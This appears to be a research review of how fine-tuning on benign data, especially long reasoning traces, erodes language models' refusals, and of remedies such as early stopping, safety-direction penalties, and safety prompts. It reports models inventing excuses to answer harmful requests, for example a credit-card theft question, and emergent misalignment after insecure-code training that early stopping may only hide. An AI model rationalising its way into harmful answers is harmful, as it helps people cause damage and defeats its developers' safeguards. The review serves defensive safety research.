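The paper's title refers to models that talk themselves out of refusing. For example, when asked how to steal customers' credit card details from a shop, s1.1-7B noted the problem, then supposed that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defenses, though nothing in the request suggested this. Phrases common in such reasoning, including "maybe the user" and "hypothetical", don't appear in the model's training data, so the model can't simply have copied them.

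The models could still identify the requests as harmful. When Yong and Bach prompted them to label each request as safe or unsafe, 95% to 99% of the labels were correct. Benign fine-tuning on short answers seems to preserve this ability too.

To examine the internal states of s1.1-7B, Yong and Bach extracted one direction associated with compliance and another associated with seeing a request as harmful. Compared with the original chat model, s1.1-7B had shifted strongly toward compliance before it wrote any reasoning. In an example they traced sentence by sentence, the excuses in the reasoning then lowered the model's internal estimate of harm. Artificially raising that estimate after an excuse could restore refusals.

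Excuses can't be the whole explanation, though, because they appeared in only 20% to 60% of the successful cases, depending on the model. In the rest, the models gave harmful answers without visibly trying to justify them. This fits the finding that s1.1-7B was already more compliant when it began to reason.

These comparisons are poor evidence about how the amount of training affects refusal. They involve finished models that different developers trained with different data and methods, with no checkpoints in between. Yong and Bach also scored answers more strictly than Ren and colleagues. They set the threshold for an unsafe answer at 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, so many answers they counted as failures would have passed in the other study. But the starting models had ASRs below 5% under the same threshold, so the threshold alone can't have produced the increase.

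In the same study, adding as few as 50 examples of safe reasoning to the training data produced a version of s1.1-7B that refused more than 95% of harmful requests and kept its reasoning performance. Training with these examples is no longer benign fine-tuning, but the result shows that a model can learn from long traces without losing its refusals.

### Smaller losses, and none at all

Results from other chat models are much less alarming. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five chat models with LoRA on reasoning traces from AM-DeepSeek, a dataset that covers mathematics, programming and general problems. The traces and answers were shorter than many in this kind of data, averaging 2,408 tokens in the 10,000-example set they used most. They measured ASR on HEx-PHI with GPT-4o mini as the judge and counted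 a score of 3 or more out of 5 as a failure.

The attack success rate roughly doubled in the two smaller Qwen2.5 models, from 10.0% to 20.3% in the 3B model and from 13.3% to 25.3% in the 7B model. Both increases are more than three standard errors. The rate did not rise in Qwen2.5-14B, Gemma 3 4B or Ministral 3 3B.

The table lists the settings, with the two main runs by Ren and colleagues at the top for comparison. Steps and cumulative learning rates are calculated, assuming the learning rate decays to zero. The ASRs in the first two rows use the stricter definition of success, so only the changes within a row are comparable.

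| Starting model and data | Examples | Epochs | Batch size | Steps | Peak learning rate | Cumulative learning rate | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B-Base, with traces | 20,480 | 8 | 256 | 640 | 5e-5 | 0.016 | 20.0 → 53.7 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base, without traces | 20,480 | 8 | 256 | 640 | 5e-5 | 0.016 | 20.0 → 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, AM-DeepSeek | 10,000 | 3 | 8 | 3,750 | 5e-5 | 0.094 | 10.0 → 20.3 |
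| Qwen2.5-7B, AM-DeepSeek | 10,000 | 4 | 16 | 2,500 | 2.5e-5 | 0.031 | 13.3 → 25.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MetaMathQA | 10,000 | 3 | 8 | 3,750 | 5e-5 | 0.094 | 10.0 → 12.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B, AM-DeepSeek | 24,337 | 3 | 8 | about 9,130 | 5e-5 | 0.23 | 12.7 → 5.0 |
| Ministral 3 3B, AM-DeepSeek | 24,337 | 3 | 8 | about 9,130 | 5e-5 | 0.23 | 34.0 → 30.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, first run | 24,000 | 3 | 2 | 36,000 | 2e-4 | 3.6 | 7.0 → 6.3 |
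| Qwen2.5-14B, second run | 10,000 | 5 | 8 | 6,250 | 5e-5 | 0.16 | 7.0 → 4.7 |

The step counts for the 3B and 7B models on AM-DeepSeek are uncertain. Zhu and colleagues list batch sizes of 8 and 16 and, separately, eight gradient accumulation steps. The table's figures are calculated on the assumption that the batch sizes already include accumulation, which would match the MetaMathQA run. If they don't, the steps and cumulative learning rates in those two rows are eight times too high.

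The cumulative learning rate doesn't predict which models lose refusals. The first 14B run had by far the highest total in the table and four times the learning rate of the 3B run, yet its ASR stayed about the same. The training was strong enough to affect the model, since its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, rose from 38.4% to 46.7%.

The results for the other two models whose ASR didn't rise are less reassuring. Ministral's AIME24 score fell from 26.3% to 2.9%, and its GPQA score fell to 19.0%, which is below chance. A model this damaged might well fail to write a useful harmful answer. Gemma's ASR fell by more than half, but its AIME24 score also fell, from 11.7% to 6.3%, while its GPQA score didn't change. Lost ability could therefore explain part of Gemma's apparent gain in safety too.

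The models whose ASR doubled did not clearly improve at reasoning. Their AIME24 scores rose from 4.2% to 5.8% in the 3B model and from 10.4% to 10.8% in the 7B model, both within the variation between repeated tests. Qwen2.5-14B, by contrast, improved at science without a measured loss of safety. A given gain in reasoning evidently does not come with a fixed amount of refusal loss.

The MetaMathQA run, like the comparison by Ren and colleagues, suggests that the form of the data matters. MetaMathQA's solutions are step by step but have no separately marked thinking section, and the 3B model's ASR rose by only 2.7 points, which is within sampling error. But the two datasets also contain different problems, so this comparison is less controlled than one that deletes the traces from a single dataset.

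### Why the results differ

The contrast is sharpest for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the starting model for both s1.1-7B and one of the runs by Zhu and colleagues. s1.1-7B, trained on 1,000 examples, was in the group with ASRs of 60% to 95%, while the model from Zhu and colleagues, trained on 10,000, reached 25.3%. The difference in scoring probably accounts for some of this gap, since a threshold of 2 counts more answers as successful attacks than a threshold of 3. The requests and training data also differed.

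Training strength may also contribute to the rise. Zhu and colleagues used LoRA for this model at a learning rate of 2.5e-5, about a fortieth of the rate O'Neill and colleagues found best for LoRA. Ren and colleagues list no LoRA settings, so they presumably trained all the weights, and their rate of 5e-5 is about 1.7 times the best one for that method. By this standard, the run with the largest rise in the table also had the strongest training. This is only a possible explanation, because the runs also differ in model, data and scoring, and removing the traces nearly eliminated the rise at the same learning rate.

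None of these three studies reports a sweep on a chat model that varies only the learning rate or the number of steps. The sweeps by Ren and colleagues come closest, but they measured reasoning rather than refusal and started from a pretrained model. A useful experiment would train one chat model on one set of traces at several learning rates and test it every few steps during the first epoch, when both the dip and much of the rise in ASR seem to occur.

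An experiment on refusal loss during training on long reasoning traces would need a different refusal margin from the one used for ordinary chat models. After this training, a model typically opens every response with a start-of-reasoning marker, whether or not it goes on to refuse, so the first token's probabilities contain almost no information about refusal. A researcher would have to measure the margin at the start of the final answer, after the reasoning, and average it over several samples, because each chain of reasoning could lead to a different decision.

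### Keeping refusals with the same amount of training

Zhu and colleagues also developed a method that kept ASR low without changing the number of steps or the learning rate. They first ran 520 harmful requests through the original model, each once with a refusal attached and once with the beginning of a compliant answer. The average difference between the model's internal states gave a safety direction Ŝ at each layer. They then added a penalty to the loss for moving along that direction during training:

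$$\text{loss} = \text{loss}_{\text{reasoning}} + \frac{0.5}{|M|}\sum_{\ell \in M}\Big[\big(h_\ell^{\text{fine-tuned}} - h_\ell^{\text{original}}\big)\cdot \hat S_\ell\Big]^2$$

Here *h* is the internal state at layer ℓ, and *M* is the set of layers to protect. The penalty does not restrict changes in any other direction.

In the 7B model, protecting five middle layers was enough to lower ASR from 25.3% to 11.3%, slightly below its starting value. In the 3B model, protecting seven layers didn't help, because the internal states still shifted in later layers. Protecting 14 layers returned ASR to 10.0%, its value before training.

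The penalty had mixed effects on reasoning. With it, the 7B model scored 15.0% on AIME24, compared with 10.8% without it, but 4.4 points lower on GPQA. The 3B model scored slightly lower on both. The penalty also made the 7B model less likely to use extended thinking. Since the harmful answers had come mostly from responses that used extended thinking, some of that model's recovered safety may come from reasoning less often rather than more safely.

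## Stopping early and what it costs

Early stopping means ending training before the planned last step, or going back to an earlier checkpoint. It can preserve a model's refusals with little loss in task performance only if the model learns most of its new task before it loses many of them. This happens in some kinds of training, but in others the model loses refusals first, and an early checkpoint can then be the worst one to keep.

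### When early stopping can work

Suppose a developer needs a task accuracy of at least *a* and will accept a rise in attack success rate (ASR) of at most *d*. Early stopping works if some checkpoint *k* meets both limits:

$$A_k \ge a \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{ASR}_k - \text{ASR}_0 \le d$$

where *A* is task accuracy and ASR₀ is the rate before training.

The table uses invented numbers to illustrate three possible timings of refusal loss, with the same task curve in each. All entries are percentages of the total change over the run.

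| Step | Task gain so far | Refusal loss, task first | Refusal loss, together | Refusal loss, refusals first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 2 | 40 | 75 |
| 20 | 70 | 5 | 70 | 95 |
| 40 | 90 | 15 | 90 | 100 |
| 80 | 97 | 50 | 97 | 100 |
| 160 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

If the full run raises the attack success rate (ASR) by 30 points and the developer will accept a rise of 5, training has to stop by the time 17% of the total rise has occurred. If the model learns the task before it loses refusals, the developer can train to step 40 and keep 90% of the task gain. If both change at the same rate, only 17% of the gain is possible within the limit. If the model loses refusals first, ASR passes the limit after about two steps, with about 9% of the gain.

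### Learning insecure code before misalignment

The best evidence for the favorable order comes from *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), a study of emergent misalignment. They used LoRA to fine-tune 12 open models on 5,400 examples of insecure code, and trained a second copy of each on secure code. One epoch took 43 steps. They say they saved a checkpoint every five steps, but most of the steps they report are multiples of four.

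They tested the models on 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". Each model completed every sentence three times, and a language-model judge scored the completions from 0 to 10. They called a model misaligned if it scored significantly worse than its copy trained on secure code. To choose a stopping point, they worked backward from the last checkpoint to the first one where the difference was not significant (p ≥ 0.05).

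Seven of 23 runs ended misaligned. For each of the seven, the table gives the final gap in alignment score, the chosen step, and how much of the insecure-coding skill the model had learned by that step.

| Model | Final gap | Chosen step | Task learned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, seed 100 | 3.06 | 8 | 93.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, seed 200 | 4.42 | 8 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, seed 200 | 2.29 | 36 | 98.5 |
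| Qwen3-235B, seed 100 | 1.02 | 24 | 96.6 |
| Qwen3-235B, seed 200 | 1.21 | 12 | 75.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base, seed 200 | 1.00 | 32 | 100.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, seed 200 | 2.06 | 28 | 87.2 |

On average, the chosen checkpoints had 93% of the final task skill, and five of the seven had at least 90%. DeepSeek-V3.1 needed only eight steps, or about 1,000 examples. The right step varied between seeds. For Qwen3-235B it was 24 with one seed and 12 with the other, so a developer can't safely copy a stopping point from an earlier run.

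OpenAI's fine-tuning service gave Schreiber and Goldstein no access to checkpoints of GPT-4o, so they lowered the learning rate to 3% of the default instead. The gap in alignment score shrank by 76.5%, from 2.38 points to 0.56. The model kept 97.7% of the task performance, so the default rate was probably far higher than this task required. They tried only one reduced rate.

A checkpoint that passes the stopping rule could still be a point or more worse than its secure-code copy, because a difference can be large without being statistically significant. With one seed, Llama-3.1-70B finished 0.99 points below its secure-code copy and counted as aligned (p = 0.051), while Qwen3-235B counted as misaligned with a gap of 1.02. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base passed with a gap of 1.34. Schreiber and Goldstein also don't report retesting the chosen checkpoints on new sentences, so some may have passed partly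 by luck.

Stopping early may only have hidden the misalignment in Qwen3-235B. Schreiber and Goldstein added hostile system prompts, which are instructions placed before the user's message, such as telling the model to be evil. The early-stopped model then gave misaligned completions 43% to 48% of the time, much closer to the fully trained model (52% to 53%) than to the secure-code copy (21% to 27%). Early stopping worked better for DeepSeek-V3.1, whose rate under the "evil" prompt was 45%, compared with 74% after full training and 36% for the secure-code copy.

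### Why this doesn't settle the benign case

Training GPT-4o on insecure code, which isn't harmless data, caused emergent misalignment with almost no loss of refusals. The model's alignment score was 13.4 percentage points lower than that of a copy trained on secure code, but it still refused 98.1% of StrongREJECT requests, against 99.0% for both the secure-code copy and the original model. Early stopping could therefore have prevented hardly any refusal loss.

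The choice of baseline matters even more. Training on secure code is itself benign fine-tuning, so comparing against the secure-code copy subtracts the damage that benign data can do. If both copies lost half their refusals by step 8, the gap between them would be zero and the checkpoint would pass. Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that training on secure code lowered alignment in some models, and their secure-code copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned completions 22% of the time without any hostile prompt. Studying refusal loss requires comparing each checkpoint with the model before fine-tuning.

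Their results also show that whether a model learns the task before its behavior degrades can depend on which behavior is measured. In the DeepSeek-V3.1-Base run in the table, misalignment stayed below the significance threshold until the model had learned 98.5% of the task. In the same run, the last checkpoint with acceptable truthfulness, measured on TruthfulQA, was at step 3, when the model had learned only 5.9% of the task. This run was an exception. In 11 of the 13 runs that lost truthfulness, stopping early avoided the loss and kept an average of 99% of the task skill.

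Early stopping failed when Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice. All 12 became misaligned. One had no acceptable checkpoint, and the other 11 had acceptable checkpoints only within the first four steps, when, on average, 38.6% of the total reduction in loss had occurred. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that the training data were too close to the behavior being tested, since bad medical advice is itself harmful.

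In experiments by Guo and colleagues, 25 steps on ordinary instructions removed most refusals, although by that reasoning such data should be a favorable case because it has nothing to do with crime. Perhaps the similarity that matters is in the form of the answer. Every Alpaca example trains the model to comply at once, which a refusal test counts as failure. This is an inference, and no study has measured that kind of similarity against the order of the two changes.

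### Early checkpoints after harmless training

With full fine-tuning, the runs by Guo and colleagues seem to fit the refusals-first column of the table. Stopping at step 25 would have preserved general knowledge but not refusals. Any useful checkpoint would have to come earlier, and they took no measurements there. With LoRA, ASR was lower after 100 examples than after 5,000 in every version of both models, so a short run would have kept more refusals. It is unknown whether a short run would have taught the model enough, because Alpaca has no task score of its own.

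Vishnubhotla and colleagues did measure task accuracy, and their results are less favorable to early stopping. Harmful answers usually peaked early and accuracy peaked late, so stopping after one epoch would often have produced a model that was less accurate and gave more harmful answers than the final one. However, the later fall in harmful answers may partly reflect lost ability, and the researchers tested only at the ends of epochs, so a good checkpoint may exist partway through the first epoch.

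### What early stopping costs in reasoning

The drawback of stopping early is easiest to see in training on long reasoning traces, where scores can fall before they rise. Ren and colleagues repeated their main run on Qwen3-14B-Base with three seeds. The table shows the average gain at each checkpoint as a share of the final gain. A negative number means the model scored lower than before training.

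| Step | Epochs | Competition math, AIME24 (%) | Programming, LiveCodeBench (%) | Science, GPQA-Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.25 | 19 | −129 | −58 |
| 40 | 0.5 | 48 | 6 | −7 |
| 80 | 1 | 65 | 26 | 20 |
| 160 | 2 | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| 320 | 4 | 91 | 93 | 84 |
| 480 | 6 | 102 | 102 | 101 |

Stopping after one epoch would sacrifice a third of the gain in competition math, three quarters of the gain in programming and four fifths of the gain in science. Stopping at step 480 would sacrifice none of these gains, but by then the run had used 97% of its cumulative learning rate, so there is little reason to expect the model to refuse much more often than it does at the end of training.

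Easier tests make early checkpoints look better. After one epoch, the model had made 73% of its final gain on MATH500, compared with 65% on the harder AIME24. A developer who uses an easy benchmark to decide when to stop may therefore stop before the model has learned the harder skill.

The dip can also affect the skill being taught. When Ren and colleagues trained the same model on programming traces, its LiveCodeBench score fell from 37.5% to 16.2% at step 40, then recovered to 36.5% after the first epoch and reached 66.9% by the end. In another run on mathematics traces, Granite-4.1-8B-Base scored 36.3% on AIME24 before training, 20.0% after one epoch and 54.7% at the end. In both cases, stopping after one epoch would have left the model worse at the target skill than before training.

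It isn't clear that accepting these losses would make the model safer, since harmful answers in the main run probably became more common at least as early as mathematics improved. A chat model might keep refusing for longer than these pretrained models did, but none of the studies above tracks both reasoning and refusal over the same fine-tuning run of a chat model.

### The 2024 comparison with safety prompts

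*Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) compared early stopping with a remedy the researchers proposed, which was to leave the safety prompt out during fine-tuning and add it only when the model is in use. The safety prompt is a standing instruction telling the model to be helpful but safe. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K for up to six epochs.

The table shows results after six epochs, averaged over three seeds. ASR is the share of the 400 direct harmful requests in DirectHarm4 for which GPT-4 gave the model's answer the worst harmfulness score.

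| Prompt in training | Prompt in use | GSM8K accuracy (%) | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| not fine-tuned | plain | 20.3 | 2.8 |
| not fine-tuned | safety | 6.5 | 0.0 |
| plain | plain | 33.4 | 11.0 |
| safety | safety | 33.5 | 18.1 |
| plain | safety | 30.0 | 1.1 |

When the prompt was the same in training and use, accuracy and attack success rate (ASR) generally rose together as training went on, so stopping earlier preserved more refusals but lowered accuracy. When the safety prompt was added only in use, ASR stayed low throughout training. The same pattern held for GPT-3.5 Turbo trained on 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 math problems. Lyu and colleagues conclude that adding the safety prompt only in use balances accuracy and safety better than early stopping does, and their charts support this for these two models.

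The method also gives up some accuracy, keeping about three quarters of the 13-point gain from the best results with a plain prompt. A different safety prompt, which also repeats the reminder after the user's message, did better, with 31.3% accuracy and an ASR of 0.2%. The protection depends on the developer controlling the prompt, so it does nothing for an open model that other people can run without the safety prompt. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and the experiments don't cover long reasoning traces.

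These curves differ from those of Vishnubhotla and colleagues, who also trained on GSM8K but found fewer harmful answers in later epochs. The two studies used different models, prompts and scorers, so the difference has no single obvious cause. A developer therefore has to measure how the number of harmful answers changes across epochs rather than assume it will rise or fall.

### A procedure for choosing a checkpoint

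The following procedure draws on the results above. No study has tested it as a whole.

1. Before training, set the task accuracy the model must reach, on a test that is hard enough to show late gains. Also set the largest acceptable rise in ASR over the original model.
2. Run the full schedule, saving checkpoints often at the start. In a 640-step run, saving at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512, and again at the end, gives 11 checkpoints. Eleven evenly spaced ones would begin at step 58, after both the 25-step collapse and the bottom of the reasoning dip.
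3. Test every checkpoint on the task, on harmful requests and on harmless requests that sound dangerous, using the prompt template planned for the finished model. Also check that the answers are coherent, by measuring perplexity or by having a judge label nonsense separately. With reasoning models, record the length of the answers as well, because very long ones are a sign that the model is still in the dip.
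4. Choose the latest checkpoint that meets every limit. It needn't come before the first checkpoint that fails, since ASR sometimes falls again. The coherence check helps to rule out a checkpoint that looks safe only because the model can no longer write a useful answer.
5. Test the chosen checkpoint and the original model on new harmful requests. Include some that resemble the training task.

The harmful requests in step 3 need to be varied and fairly difficult. After six epochs with a plain prompt, the Llama model in the study by Lyu and colleagues had an ASR of 0.3% on AdvBench but 11.0% on DirectHarm4, so a developer who tested only on AdvBench would have missed the problem.

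The limit on refusal loss should apply to the top of the plausible range and not to the best estimate. With a one-sided 95% bound, the rule is

$$\text{rise in ASR} + 1.645 \times \text{SE}_{\text{paired}} \le d$$

Suppose that on a test of 50 requests, six answers change from refused to unsafe and two change the other way. The unsafe rate rises by 8 points with a standard error of 5.5, which isn't significant (p ≈ 0.15), so the checkpoint would pass a significance rule like Schreiber and Goldstein's. But the upper bound on the rise is 17 points, which would exceed any reasonable limit. With 500 requests and the same proportions, the standard error is 1.8 points, the rise is clearly significant and the upper bound is 11 points. A smaller test therefore makes it easier for a bad checkpoint to pass a significance rule, but harder for it to pass a limit on the upper bound.

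If no checkpoint meets both limits, stopping early can't solve the problem for that run, so the developer has to change the training or add another protection.

### Comparing the cost with other methods

Early stopping needs no extra training, but testing the checkpoints takes some computing. Training on 8,000 examples of 400 tokens each for three epochs processes 9.6 million tokens. Testing 11 checkpoints on 800 prompts with 300-token answers generates about 2.6 million tokens. Generating a token takes roughly a third of the arithmetic of training on one, so the tests add about 9% to the training compute, plus the compute for the judge. The table compares this with the other options.

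| Method | Extra training | What needs testing | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | none | every checkpoint | loses skills that develop late |
| Lower learning rate | one full run per rate | every run | learns less, or needs more steps |
| Mixing in the original weights | none | every mixture | may dilute the new skill |
| Safety prompt only in use | none | the final model | some accuracy, and users may remove it |
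| Safety examples | usually a few percent | the final model | needless refusals, weaker on unfamiliar requests |

Lowering the learning rate and stopping early may have nearly the same effect when both rates are low. If the outcome depended only on the cumulative learning rate, halving the rate would produce the same model as stopping the original run halfway, and a developer could take that model from the saved checkpoints without training again. The low-rate runs by Ren and colleagues fit this idea, since their mathematics scores matched those of early checkpoints from the default run. A lower rate can improve on early stopping only when large updates themselves cause damage, as they seemed to in the Alpaca runs by Qi and colleagues. In that case, it makes sense to lower the rate and train for more steps, because stopping early doesn't make the updates smaller.

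Mixing the original weights into the finished model also takes little extra compute, because a developer can try several proportions after a single training run. An equal mix worked well for Kim and colleagues, but they measured general chat quality, so it is unknown how much an equal mix would weaken a reasoning skill that took a lot of training to learn.

Holding a model close to its original behavior interferes most with learning when the new task is unusual. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested a KL penalty, which adds to the loss whenever the model's output probabilities move away from the original ones. After training on bad legal, medical or security advice, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave misaligned answers 20% to 26% of the time without the penalty and about 2% of the time with it. But with the penalty,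 the model could not learn algebra in which the operators had swapped meanings. It scored 0% to 1%, against 30% to 38% with ordinary fine-tuning. The penalty did no harm on questions in Faroese, also a new skill, where the model scored 44.6% with it and 41.6% without it. These experiments concern emergent misalignment, so they are better evidence of how the penalty affects learning than of how well it preserves refusals.

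A few safety examples probably give the most protection for the least effort when the developer is free to change the data. Ten refusals restored safety after the 25-step collapse, and 50 examples of safe reasoning protected a model trained on long traces. Kaczér and colleagues found that even harmless examples can help against emergent misalignment. They added 5% general instruction data, choosing answers to which misaligned models assigned much lower probability than an aligned model did. This reduced misaligned answers by 94% on average and didn't impair learning on their benign tasks. They removed refusals from the added data because including them led to more incoherent answers to ordinary questions.

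Safety examples protect less well against requests that don't resemble them. Lyu and colleagues mixed 2,483 harmful requests with safe answers into the GSM8K data. With a plain prompt, this lowered ASR on DirectHarm4 from 11.0% to 0.25%. They then wrote 100 requests that begin like a school math problem and end by asking for a post that encourages dangerous behavior. On these, ASR was 4% before training, 22% after training on GSM8K alone and 14% with the safety examples. With only 100 requests, the drop from 22% to 14% could be chance. Adding the safety prompt to the safety examples lowered ASR to 4%.
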